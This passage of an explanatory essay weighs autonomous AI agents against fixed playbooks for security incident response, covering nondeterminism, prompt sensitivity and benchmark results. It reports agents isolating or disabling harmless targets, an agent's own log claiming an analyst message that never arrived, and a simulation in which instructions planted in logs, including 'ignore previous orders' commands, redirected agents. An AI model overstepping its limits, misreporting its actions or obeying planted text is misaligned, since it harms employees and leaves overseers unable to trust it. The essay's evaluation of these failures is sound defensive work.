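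The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed were mostly reluctant to go even that far. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers spoke to seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or CISOs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisations to find weaknesses. All 25 had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe. Some of their doubts were about general-purpose chatbots and models that newer ones have since replaced, but others were about problems in their own organisations, such as security tools that don't share data.

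One analyst in the study considered automated response too risky, but another thought acting late was more dangerous than a model's mistake. The second analyst said that accidentally locking an account was "not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock it the next day. The study doesn't report how many people held each view, though it found that only a minority would trust a model to make autonomous decisions.

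The second analyst is right about most accounts, but not about a payroll clerk's just before payday, and mistakes with machines can do more harm. One SOC manager worried about a model isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner. The manager had seen a model repeatedly flag the company's backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. An analyst can dismiss that alert, but an agent with permission to block the transfers might have left the company without backups. It is much easier to justify giving an agent "some" authority over an ordinary email account than over a server the whole company uses.

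Most interviewees also wanted models to lean towards false positives, since a person can discard a false alarm but may never notice a missed attack. This makes sense when the model produces alerts for people to check. But if the model can also disable accounts, it will lock out more innocent employees before anyone has checked the alerts.

The interviewees worried most about over-reliance on the model, which got the highest risk rating in almost every interview. They feared that analysts would come to trust a model's verdict and let a real attack through. The manager with the backup problem described how this could happen. People who find that a model works at home skip one review at work, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change.

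The risk that analysts will stop reading the proposals they approve is usually an argument against delegation, but it also weakens the main alternative, having an analyst approve everything. An approver who doesn't read the proposals delays containment without making it safer. A SOC with this problem might do better to let the agent end sessions by itself, within fixed limits, and save its analysts' attention for lockouts and servers. It would then have to make sure that the analysts examine those cases.

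### The comparison with human analysts

Some of these worries apply to people too. In the study by Stevens and colleagues, staff with the same guides wrote playbooks of very different quality, and novice and experienced technicians got different results from the same instructions. People who spoke to Thurner and colleagues said analysts stop checking a model's work partly because of fatigue, burnout and time pressure, which presumably affect the analysts' own investigations too. So it would be unfair to reject an agent merely because its decisions vary. The company in Leeds should compare it with the analyst who would take the alert at 2:10 in the morning, or with no analyst if nobody works that shift.

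Comparing an agent with human analysts requires measuring both on the same alerts. Hammar and colleagues tested their planner against other models, not against analysts, and Thurner and colleagues list a trial of analysts working with and without a model as future research. Until someone runs such a trial in a given SOC, analysts' inconsistency doesn't establish that an agent would do better there.

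An agent's mistakes can also be more clustered than people's, even when they are equally common. Suppose that 100 employees fly to the same conference and that analysts wrongly lock out 5% of travellers. If the analysts' mistakes are independent, about five employees lose access, and the chance of more than 15 doing so is below one in 10,000. Now suppose that copies of one model handle all 100 alerts, with a 5% chance that the model misclassifies conference travel and locks out all 100 employees in the same week. The expected number of lockouts is still five, but a mass lockout is much more likely.

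Analysts who trained together share blind spots, and two copies of a model may decide differently when they read different tickets. But a company that replaces 20 analysts with 20 copies of an agent still gets judgements that are less independent. Berroubache similarly writes in InfoQ that when a SOC depends on one large model, a single edit to the instructions changes how the entire SOC behaves. This also makes a known mistake quicker to correct, since the team can change one set of instructions instead of retraining 20 people.

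Agents and playbooks both repeat their mistakes, so repetition is no reason to prefer playbooks to agents, though it is a reason to prefer people to either. The playbook's advantage is that a reviewer can find the mistake before someone's travel triggers it.

People, unlike agents, are also answerable for what they do. One CISO in the interviews asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor. The CISO added that customers whose files an attacker had encrypted would want accountability and would not care about the technology. An analyst who expects to explain a payroll lockout the next morning has a good reason to phone the employee first. An agent can be told to make the same call, but it has no job or reputation to lose if it doesn't.

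The company should probably put a named manager in charge of the agent. If the agent locks out the payroll clerk, the company can ask her why the agent had permission to disable accounts, and she can take that permission away. But the agent, not the manager, weighed the conference against the mailbox rule, and she may have been asleep at the time.

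## Determinism, predictability and correctness

A manager who is accountable for an agent's lockouts will want to know what it will do while she is asleep. She could be asking whether its behavior is deterministic, predictable or correct, though people often treat the question as only about determinism.

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for exactly the same input and starting state. It is predictable if a person can work out in advance what it will do in a given case. It is correct if it takes the action the organisation would want, given what is really happening.

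A playbook can be deterministic and predictable and still take the wrong action every time. Suppose a playbook blocks the source address of any burst of failed logins. The company then puts a proxy in front of its login page, and the logs start to record the proxy's address instead of the visitor's. Anyone who knows about the proxy can predict that the playbook will block it, and shut out the staff, whenever someone tries to guess a password.

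Each property can also occur without the other two. A rule that isolates a laptop whenever a checksum of the alert text is even is deterministic, but nobody could predict the result from reading the alert, and it is right only by luck. A playbook that disables every account with a foreign login and then assigns the ticket to a random analyst is not deterministic, but the finance employee can still predict that it will wrongly lock her out in Lisbon. An analyst who phones the employee one night and searches the help-desk tickets on another may make the right decision both times, although nobody could have predicted either decision.

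Steady results are not evidence of correctness. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026), language models drafted response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC, and the rate of policy violations stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% across three reruns.

### Where playbooks vary

A playbook's code is deterministic, but the data in the systems it queries can change. Suppose a playbook blocks any IP address that an outside reputation service scores above 80 out of 100 for past abuse. An address scores 40 when the first alert arrives, so the playbook doesn't block it. Half an hour later, other companies have reported the address and its score is 85, so an identical alert leads to a block. The playbook is still deterministic because the score is part of its input, but an analyst who looks only at the alerts will see two different responses to the same event.

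Lookups can also fail. If the inventory in Leeds takes too long to respond, a careless author may have let the empty reply count as "device absent". An employee who travels with her registered phone and creates a mailbox rule would then lose her account only when the inventory is down. Treating "no answer" as a third result for each of the three lookups raises the number of cases from eight to 27, which a reviewer can still check on paper.

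Another, less obvious fault in the Leeds playbook is that its outcome depends on whether the playbook or the log platform is a few seconds faster. The playbook checks whether a login comes from a new country by searching the account's last 90 days of logins. If the log platform has already stored the Lisbon login when the search runs, the search finds Portugal and the country no longer counts as new. The playbook then sends the alert to the analysts' queue instead of locking the account.

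Two playbooks can also act on the same machine. One might isolate an infected laptop from the network while another copies the laptop's memory over the network as evidence. If the isolation happens before the copy finishes, the copy fails. Each playbook is deterministic by itself, but the outcome depends on which finishes first, and neither author decided that.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents' behavior varies, points out that fixing a model's random choices cannot keep a database unchanged or prevent a timeout. Playbooks have the same problem, but outside changes affect a playbook through lookups and actions specified in advance, whereas an agent chooses during the incident which systems to consult.

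### Why an agent's output varies

Agents also vary for reasons that begin inside the model. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

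Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If those tokens began requests for four of the tools in Leeds, the probabilities would be as follows.

| Temperature | Search tickets | End sessions | Message analyst | Disable account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

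At temperature 1, about one run in fifty would disable the account at this step instead of searching the tickets. The sampler draws tokens using a deterministic pseudorandom number generator, so a run with the same seed and everything else fixed will produce the same tokens.

Even at temperature zero, when the program always takes the token with the highest score, its output can vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a total. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which its chips add numbers. For the login in Leeds, the token scores may therefore differ slightly between a busy night and a quiet one. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can reverse their ranking, and all the text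 after that point may change.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. When the researchers changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate test, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

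Numerical differences this small change the model's top token only when the two leading scores are nearly equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing.

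Even a 0.19% rate can affect many long answers. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 43% of 300-token answers would differ somewhere. On school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed between the two batch sizes. Training the model to widen the gap between its two leading tokens reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

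*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and chips. Numerical variation hardly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent at temperature zero would therefore probably respond consistently to an obvious attack but inconsistently to a borderline login, and borderline logins are the main reason for using an agent.

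Overall scores can hide this variation. *MemCode* (2026) describes six runs, at temperature zero, of a system built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The number of correct answers varied by only 13 out of 1,540. But two runs with the same total can still disagree about individual questions, and the finance employee is affected by the decision about a single account.

Many SOCs can't set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, its Opus models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature except the default, and temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, requires a temperature of 1 or no setting, according to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. *GPT-5 models*, a thread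 on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar refusal from GPT-5.

A new version of a model can behave differently with the same instructions. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 tends to call tools less often than Opus 4.6 and follows instructions more literally. After such an upgrade, the agent in Leeds might stop searching the help-desk tickets without being told to. The company can stay on one dated version only until the provider retires it. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. SOAR vendors also update and retire software, but an update doesn't normally change how a playbook's IF conditions work.

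The wording and layout of a model's input also affect its output. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which accuracy changed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats, and a 2025 study in which tool descriptions changed how often models selected a tool by an order of magnitude. The 76-point change is an extreme case, and some newer models look much steadier on average. When NVIDIA varied the wording, the answer format and the position of the problem in the prompt for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model's average scores on three tests had a standard deviation of less than one point. NVIDIA acknowledges that such edits can still change individual answers. Training models to follow instructions probably helps. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all the models trained this way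 were less sensitive than the untuned versions.

The agent's loop can amplify any of these differences, because each tool result becomes part of what the model reads next. If an agent opens the mailbox first, it sees the suspicious rule before it knows about the conference. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, and the temperature was 1. Sixty percent of the divergences between runs began in the first two steps.

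The models mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs they gave the tools were less consistent, at 0.69. When the order of tools was more consistent, 90.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Variation in the inputs had no clear effect on success, but that may not hold for incident response. In an office task, two inputs may differ only in date format, whereas a different input to a tool that disables accounts could disable the wrong account.

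### A perfectly repeatable agent

Suppose the company in Leeds removes the randomness by running a fixed copy of a model on its own server, with a fixed seed and arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch. During tests, the tools return recorded results. The agent now gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so 1,000 reruns of the Lisbon login all produce the same decision.

With a deterministic agent, the team could replay a past decision, or edit the instructions and know that chance had not caused any change in the result. But the manager still wouldn't know what the agent will do next week, when a salesperson signs in from Porto on a borrowed tablet and the help-desk ticket contains a typing error. Nobody can yet work out the answer by reading the model's weights, as a reviewer can by reading the playbook. The team would have to run the agent on the exact text of the logs and the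 ticket, which won't exist until the incident happens.

The manager needs much less information to predict the playbook. Once she has the three yes-or-no answers, her prediction covers every login with those answers, whatever else the ticket contains. With the agent, she doesn't know which differences matter. For example, a software update might start writing device names in capitals in the log. She would ignore that, but it changes the model's input and therefore its scores. If two actions had nearly equal scores, the repeatable agent might always disable the account when given the old log line and never disable it when given the new one.

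*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports something similar in a scientific task, where models had to pick and rank 20 genes from a fixed table of data. For some models, a small change in the wording of the request replaced most of the list, even when each wording gave highly stable lists in repeated runs. The two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following a real difference in the request.

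*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compares how often wording and chance changed the verdicts of a language model judging which of two answers was better. Several changes to the model's instructions reversed its verdicts about two to three percentage points more often than rerunning the same instructions did. Another change, which framed the task as coding assistance, reversed them no more often than reruns did. If response decisions are similar, most small edits to a log will leave most decisions unchanged, but the manager won't know in advance which edits will change decisions.

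Removing the randomness from an agent's token sampling hides borderline cases. If an agent that samples its tokens disables an account in 60 of 100 test runs, the team learns that the case is borderline. A repeatable agent gives the same answer in all 100 runs, whether the probabilities of its options were far apart or nearly equal. To tell whether a case is borderline, testers would have to look at those probabilities or try the case in several wordings.

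### How much of the contrast is randomness

Randomness is probably a smaller difference between agents and playbooks than unpredictability. An organisation that runs its own model can remove most of the randomness with some loss of speed, and playbooks also vary a little. Customers of hosted models have less control, and testing is harder for them because they have to run each case many times. Even if every agent were repeatable, people would still be unable to work out what one would do in a new case. This is a judgement based on how the two systems work, since none of these experiments measured the effects of both randomness and unpredictability on response decisions.

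Playbooks can also be hard to predict in a large SOAR installation. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow over a million combinations, and a company may have hundreds of playbooks, some of which start others. The people who wrote them may have left. An experienced analyst might well predict an agent's response to a routine phishing email more reliably than the combined effect of all those playbooks.

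People can find out far more about their playbooks than they usually know. To predict how a playbook with twenty conditions will handle a single case, an engineer has to check at most twenty facts. She can also answer some questions for every case at once. For example, she can learn whether any playbook can disable a critical account without approval by finding each line that disables an account and reading the conditions above it. Barbieri and colleagues designed the rule engine that checks their models' plans with similar guarantees. It always finishes, and running it again on a corrected plan changes nothing.

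Edits to a playbook are also easier to follow. Changing one condition can affect only the cases that reach it, whereas an edit to an agent's instructions can affect any decision, by an amount that depends on the model. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), replacing instructions that encouraged tool use with ones that stressed safety changed the rate of safe tool calls by 21 points in one model and 57 in another.

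Playbooks that act on a statistical detector's score or a language model's label don't have these advantages, because the engineer can't predict the score or label, even though they can follow every step after it arrives. When two playbooks race to act on the same laptop, nobody can predict the result until someone sets the order they run in.

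## How consistent and accurate agents' response decisions are

The company in Leeds can't predict its agent's decisions, so it has to rely on tests. Researchers published several in 2026, using recorded or simulated incidents. The results differ a lot, partly because the researchers tested different models and counted different things as mistakes.

### Response plans for 200 real incidents

Barbieri and colleagues' May 2026 experiment, the test closest to a SOC's daily work, used 200 real incidents that analysts had already closed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the response plans but could not change any system.

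Each model received details of each incident, a sample of the telemetry and a list of five possible actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outside address, or restore a machine. The list marked isolation and restoration as needing approval. Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once with only this material and once with the SOC policy added to the prompt. The researchers then counted the plans that broke at least one policy rule.

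| Model | Without policy text | With policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 47.0% |

The policy text made Claude's plans much worse by this measure, almost entirely because more of them included an unapproved restoration. The share that did rose from 32.5% to 86.5%, while the share with an unapproved isolation went from 4.0% to 4.5%. The added text named restoration as an action that needs approval, which may have led Claude to include it more often. Barbieri and colleagues measured the effect but did not establish its cause. They regard GPT-5.2's seven-point improvement as barely detectable.

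Both models had the same rules and incidents and ran at a temperature of zero. A SOC that tuned its instructions on one model and then switched to the other could get the opposite of what it expected.

### What counted as a violation

Barbieri and colleagues required each plan to be a bare list of action names, with no way to request approval. A model could either list the restoration of a machine, which counted as a violation, or leave it out. In a SOC with approval gates, sending the proposed restoration to an analyst would be correct. The 87% figure therefore does not mean that Claude would have restored machines without permission in 87% of incidents. The researchers also ran a second analysis that kept actions like this in the plans for a person to approve, but their main results treat them as violations.

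The analysts' own responses to the same incidents had no violations, but this is weak evidence that the models are more reckless. The researchers had no approval logs, so they reconstructed the analysts' actions by matching tasks in the case records to the five actions, mostly by keyword. They also used the matching rules to fill in the approval for isolating a machine. None of the analysts' tasks matched restoration, so the analysts could not break the rule about restoring machines.

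According to the published counts, the models committed 466 violations across all 800 plans: 431 restorations and 35 isolations. These are also the exact numbers of restorations and isolations that the models proposed but that were missing from the analysts' records. In effect, a plan broke the policy when it included one of these two sensitive actions and the analysts had not taken that action. The analysts were bound to score zero by that standard because they were compared with their own records.

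The models often proposed restoring machines when the analysts had not. Restoration can destroy evidence, so an agent with permission to restore machines would be dangerous if it acted on every such plan. But the experiment measured agreement with past practice, and the analysts' records are an odd standard of correctness. They record an isolation in 191 of the 200 incidents and an administrator credential reset in 191, so the analysts seem to have followed a standard list of tasks more than they judged each incident separately. The models left out about two thirds of those resets. Some of these omissions may have been mistakes, but others may have been correct because the reset was unnecessary.

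### Stable totals and changing decisions

In Barbieri and colleagues' three reruns, the violation rate was 87.0% to 87.5%, or 174 to 175 of 200 incidents. They do not make clear whether this rate covers only Claude's plans with the policy text or all four plans for each incident. Across all the plans, unapproved restorations ranged from 422 to 435, and unapproved isolations stayed at 35.

These totals are very steady, but they don't show whether the agent got the same incidents wrong each time. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in 5% of 200 incidents. It might get the same ten wrong in every run, perhaps because they all involve a tool it misunderstands, or it might have a 5% chance of getting any given incident wrong in each run. Both patterns produce about ten wrong decisions per run.

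| | The same ten always fail | Each fails one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in one run | 10 | about 10, usually 7 to 13 |
| Incidents that fail in both of two runs | 10 | 0.5 on average |
| Incidents that fail at least once in five runs | 10 | about 45 |
| Failures if the majority of three runs decides | 10 | 1 or 2 |

The chance that an incident gets through all five runs without a failure is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The other 23%, or about 45 of the 200 incidents, fail at least once.

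Consistent and random failures need different remedies. If an agent always fails on the same ten incidents, the SOC team can find out what they have in common and send such cases to an analyst, but running the agent again wastes money. If the failures are random, there is no pattern to find, but taking the majority decision from three runs removes most of them. An agent with random failures might also handle the finance employee's Lisbon login correctly in every test and still lock her out in live use.

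Comparing two runs incident by incident is usually enough to tell these cases apart. The spread of the totals is weaker evidence. If each of the 200 incidents had an independent 87% chance of a violation, the total would typically change by about five incidents from one run to the next, and three totals would fall within one incident of each other only about 3% of the time. Most of the decisions in the reruns were therefore probably stable. But the totals would also fit a mixture in which eight borderline incidents went either way at random, and a SOC would want to know which incidents those were.

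Some studies of related security tasks have found that individual verdicts often change between runs even when overall scores stay steady. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested tools that look for malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. With the model Qwen3.6, overall accuracy barely changed over three runs in 23 of 28 settings, but two of the tools often changed their verdicts on individual skills. The paper also cites a report that another tool changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs, even at temperature zero.

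*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) had models search website code for a known flaw three times under identical conditions. No model gave the same results every time, although Gemini came close. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had fairly stable scores on most kinds of incident analysis but did not consistently use the same commands to answer similar questions.

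Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had a model classify 169 security alerts twice at temperature zero and got the same verdict both times for every alert. But the same study reports a background rate of about 10% for changed verdicts in an experiment that compared attacks with and without extra text in the logs. Those changes could come from small differences in the input or from randomness in the model. Canale also notes that Gemini 4, the newest model in the study, is not deterministic at temperature zero when it reasons before answering.

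Wording can reverse a response decision too. In *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, Sleeba C and Nath (2026) asked a DeepSeek model in five slightly different ways whether to shut down a computer that might have ransomware. Three answers advised shutting it down immediately and two advised against it. The researchers consider shutdown wrong because it could erase the encryption keys from the computer's memory, but they note that some official advice recommends immediate shutdown. Five chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the inconsistency can affect a decision with permanent consequences.

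### Containment during a simulated attack

None of these studies let a model contain an attack in progress. *OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) did so in a simulation. Each episode begins with a phishing email. The attacker then uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, gets access to data and tries to send it out of the company. A language model plays the attacker, but fixed rules limit it to moves that fit the scenario.

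The defending agent has up to 15 steps. It can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit a final report. The attack continues while the agent investigates. Barnes scores the agent's actions rather than its report, so an agent that names the right culprit but isolates the wrong server is still penalized.

Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each.

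| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment action | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless machines, domains or users. The 82.5% for GPT-5.2 is the share of episodes with at least one such mistake, not the share of its actions that were wrong. Roughly three in ten of the models' containment actions were against the wrong targets.

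Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated, meaning that it showed some restraint. It waited longest before acting and made mistakes in the fewest episodes, but it took no containment action in 15 of the 40. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it made at least one mistake in 18 (72%). Among episodes where the other models acted, the rate was 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Claude made mistakes in fewer episodes mostly because it acted in fewer, rather than because it chose its targets better.

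The evidence measure supports the same conclusion. It is the share of actions for which the agent had first looked up trustworthy evidence about the machine, domain or user it was acting against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so for only 39.2% of its actions, hardly more than GPT-5.2, although it waited more than twice as long. An agent can therefore investigate for ten steps and still not check the account it is about to disable.

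Barnes also planted instructions in the material the agents read. Blunt commands to ignore previous orders worked in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model. Text that imitated the language of the incident worked 25% of the time against GPT-5.2, 20% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% against Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Attempts that used several steps or languages worked 10% of the time against DeepSeek 3.2, 7% against GPT-5.2, 5% against Gemini 3 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barnes counted an attempt as successful if the agent's request to a tool included a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. This may overstate the harm, because an agent that merely searched the logs for a suspicious domain would apparently count as deceived.

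The simulation's sample is also small, at 40 episodes per model. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of episodes with a mistake runs from about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and from about 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models probably do differ, but the order of the others could be due to chance. It is also unclear how many different scenarios the models faced, because Barnes lists 20 at the standard level of difficulty but says the evaluation used 40. If each model saw 20 scenarios twice, the sample contains less information than 40 different scenarios would provide.

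The overall score does not penalize an agent for failing to contain the attack, and it caps the penalty for wrong actions. An agent can therefore score well by acting against nearly everything. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score despite making mistakes in 65% of its episodes. Barnes warns against deploying a model based on this score alone.

The simulation's design probably encouraged the models to act. The instructions listed every containment tool with an example of how to use it, but as in the experiment with 200 real incidents, an unsure model had no way to ask an analyst and wait for an answer. The Leeds agent can message an analyst, so it might make fewer mistakes of this kind. However, every episode contained a real attack, so the simulation measures whether agents hit the wrong targets during an attack, but not what they do when an alert has a harmless cause, such as an employee travelling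 to a conference.

### Dismissed attacks and false alarms

An agent that contains one attack too readily may still dismiss another without enough investigation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario. Real attack activity had caused 225 of them. The model could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst.

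The researchers organised the model's investigation in five ways. In the simplest, the model could run a few searches before deciding. Others had it keep searching, review its own answer or take a vote among three investigations. The simplest did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts and caught the same 32. Whether the other 167 were caught depended on the approach, even though the model, alerts and search tools were the same. Each approach handled each alert only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

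Empty search results explain many of the mistakes. When the approach that kept searching found nothing, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search can come back empty because nothing happened or because the agent looked in the wrong place. In Leeds, an agent that misspelled the employee's username would find no suspicious mailbox rule and might conclude that the account was safe.

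Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and judge the dispute. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement using the same model, but the researchers designed the system after studying the mistakes on these alerts, so new alerts would be a harder test.

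These alerts are also easier for a fixed rule than for an agent. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated those two kinds of alert and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones. No SOC should use that playbook, because it would close almost every other kind of attack, and its author would need to know in advance which rules the attacks would trigger. But because such a simple playbook does so well on this sample, the agents' scores on it can't show that an agent is better than a playbook.

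*SIR-Bench* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Its 794 test cases come from 129 patterns of real incidents. The agent it evaluated recognised 97.1% of the true attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. The study gives a range of 70% to 80% for human analysts on false alarms, so the agent rejected them about as well as people do. This error rate may be acceptable when a colleague then looks more closely, but an agent that contained everything it believed to be an attack would act on more than a quarter of the false alarms.

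These two studies used different agents and different alerts, so they don't show whether language models generally tend to dismiss alerts or accept them. A SOC can't assume from one study's error rate that its own agent will err in the same direction.

### Incomplete repairs

Containing an attack does not remove everything the attacker left behind. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well 23 models could plan the repair. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines with different methods and gave each model a copy of each machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The model had to work out what had happened and write a plan to fix it. Three other language models graded the answers against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

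Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% for finding problems and planning repairs. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. On average, they found 58.8% of the hidden ways back in that attackers leave on a machine, compared with 75.4% of the more visible traces of the intrusion.

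No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. A partial plan is useful to an analyst who will complete it, but it is more dangerous if the agent carries it out and closes the case, because the attacker can return to a machine everyone believes is clean. Playbooks can also leave a machine only partly fixed, but Wang and colleagues did not test any.

### Results for Gemini 4

Most of these figures are for models that are no longer the newest. Canale's November 2026 study compares Gemini 4 with a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and the results suggest that newer or larger models perform better. The study simulates a 200-employee company with a stream of attacks and harmless activity that resembles attacks. Conventional software combines weak signals into alerts, and the model decides which alerts to close.

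In one two-day run, the software raised alerts for 39 of 73 attacks. Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of those 39, so no analyst would have seen them. Gemini 4 did the same for 12. Both removed about 90% of the false alerts, which would save analysts a lot of work, but losing even 12 of 39 detected attacks is a serious drawback. Canale got better results by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close.

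Canale also simulated letting the model's verdicts trigger containment. When the model was at least 80% confident that an alert was malicious, the system immediately isolated the person or machine. Benign verdicts closed the alert, and all other alerts went to a person. For comparison, Canale simulated a SOC where people reviewed every alert.

| | Model contains automatically | People review every alert |
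|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Alerts for people to review each day | 6 | 76 |

Automation was about three times faster and needed far less of people's time, but it contained barely half as many attacks. On average, two of its 16 daily actions isolated harmless targets, one of which was an engineer handling an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this only to 1.3 wrong actions out of 14. The reviewers in this comparison were also simulated, so it doesn't show how real analysts would have performed.

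The proportion of wrong actions, two out of 16, depends on how common attacks are, and the simulated company suffers about 49 a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real one would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would still isolate about two harmless targets a day but would correctly contain an attack only about once a week, or roughly 14 wrong isolations for every right one. The company in Leeds would therefore need to know how often its agent acts on ordinary logins, because nearly all of its logins are ordinary.

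## What the record of a decision can show

Suppose that at 02:14, two days before payday, the security software at the company in Leeds cuts the payroll server off from the network. By nine o'clock the payroll staff can't work, and the people at the morning review have to establish what the software did, why it did it, whether it would do the same again, and who is accountable.

The server's nightly backup had sent 31 GB in an hour to an outside address the server had never used before. The backup provider had moved to new equipment on Monday, and nobody had told the SOC.

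### Two logs of the same isolation

If a playbook isolated the server, its log might look like this.

```
02:14:07  playbook   large-transfer, version 14
          server     PAYROLL-01
          sent       31 GB in the past hour    (limit: 20 GB)
          address    not on approved list      (list of 3 March)
          branch     4: isolate
02:14:09  result     server isolated
```

Anyone with a copy of version 14 can enter these two values and get the same branch. They can also work out that a transfer below 20 GB, or an entry for the new address on the approved list, would have prevented the isolation. The log therefore gives a complete causal account of what the software did. It also shows that the playbook will isolate the server again at the next backup unless someone updates the list, and the change history names the person who approved version 14. The list may have changed by morning,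 so the account is complete only because the log stores the values the playbook looked up. If a branch depended on a language model's label, the account would include the label but not explain how the model arrived at it.

Now suppose an agent isolated the server. The agent's log contains its instructions, the model version, the alert, and each tool request with its result. Before acting, the agent read a help-desk ticket about a "backup migration this week" and a bulletin about a gang that steals payroll data. It then isolated the server and wrote that a large nighttime transfer to an unknown address was consistent with data theft.

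If the program running the tools records the agent's requests, that record shows what the agent did about as reliably as a playbook's log shows what the playbook did. The agent's own report is weaker evidence, because it could describe a message to an analyst that never arrived.

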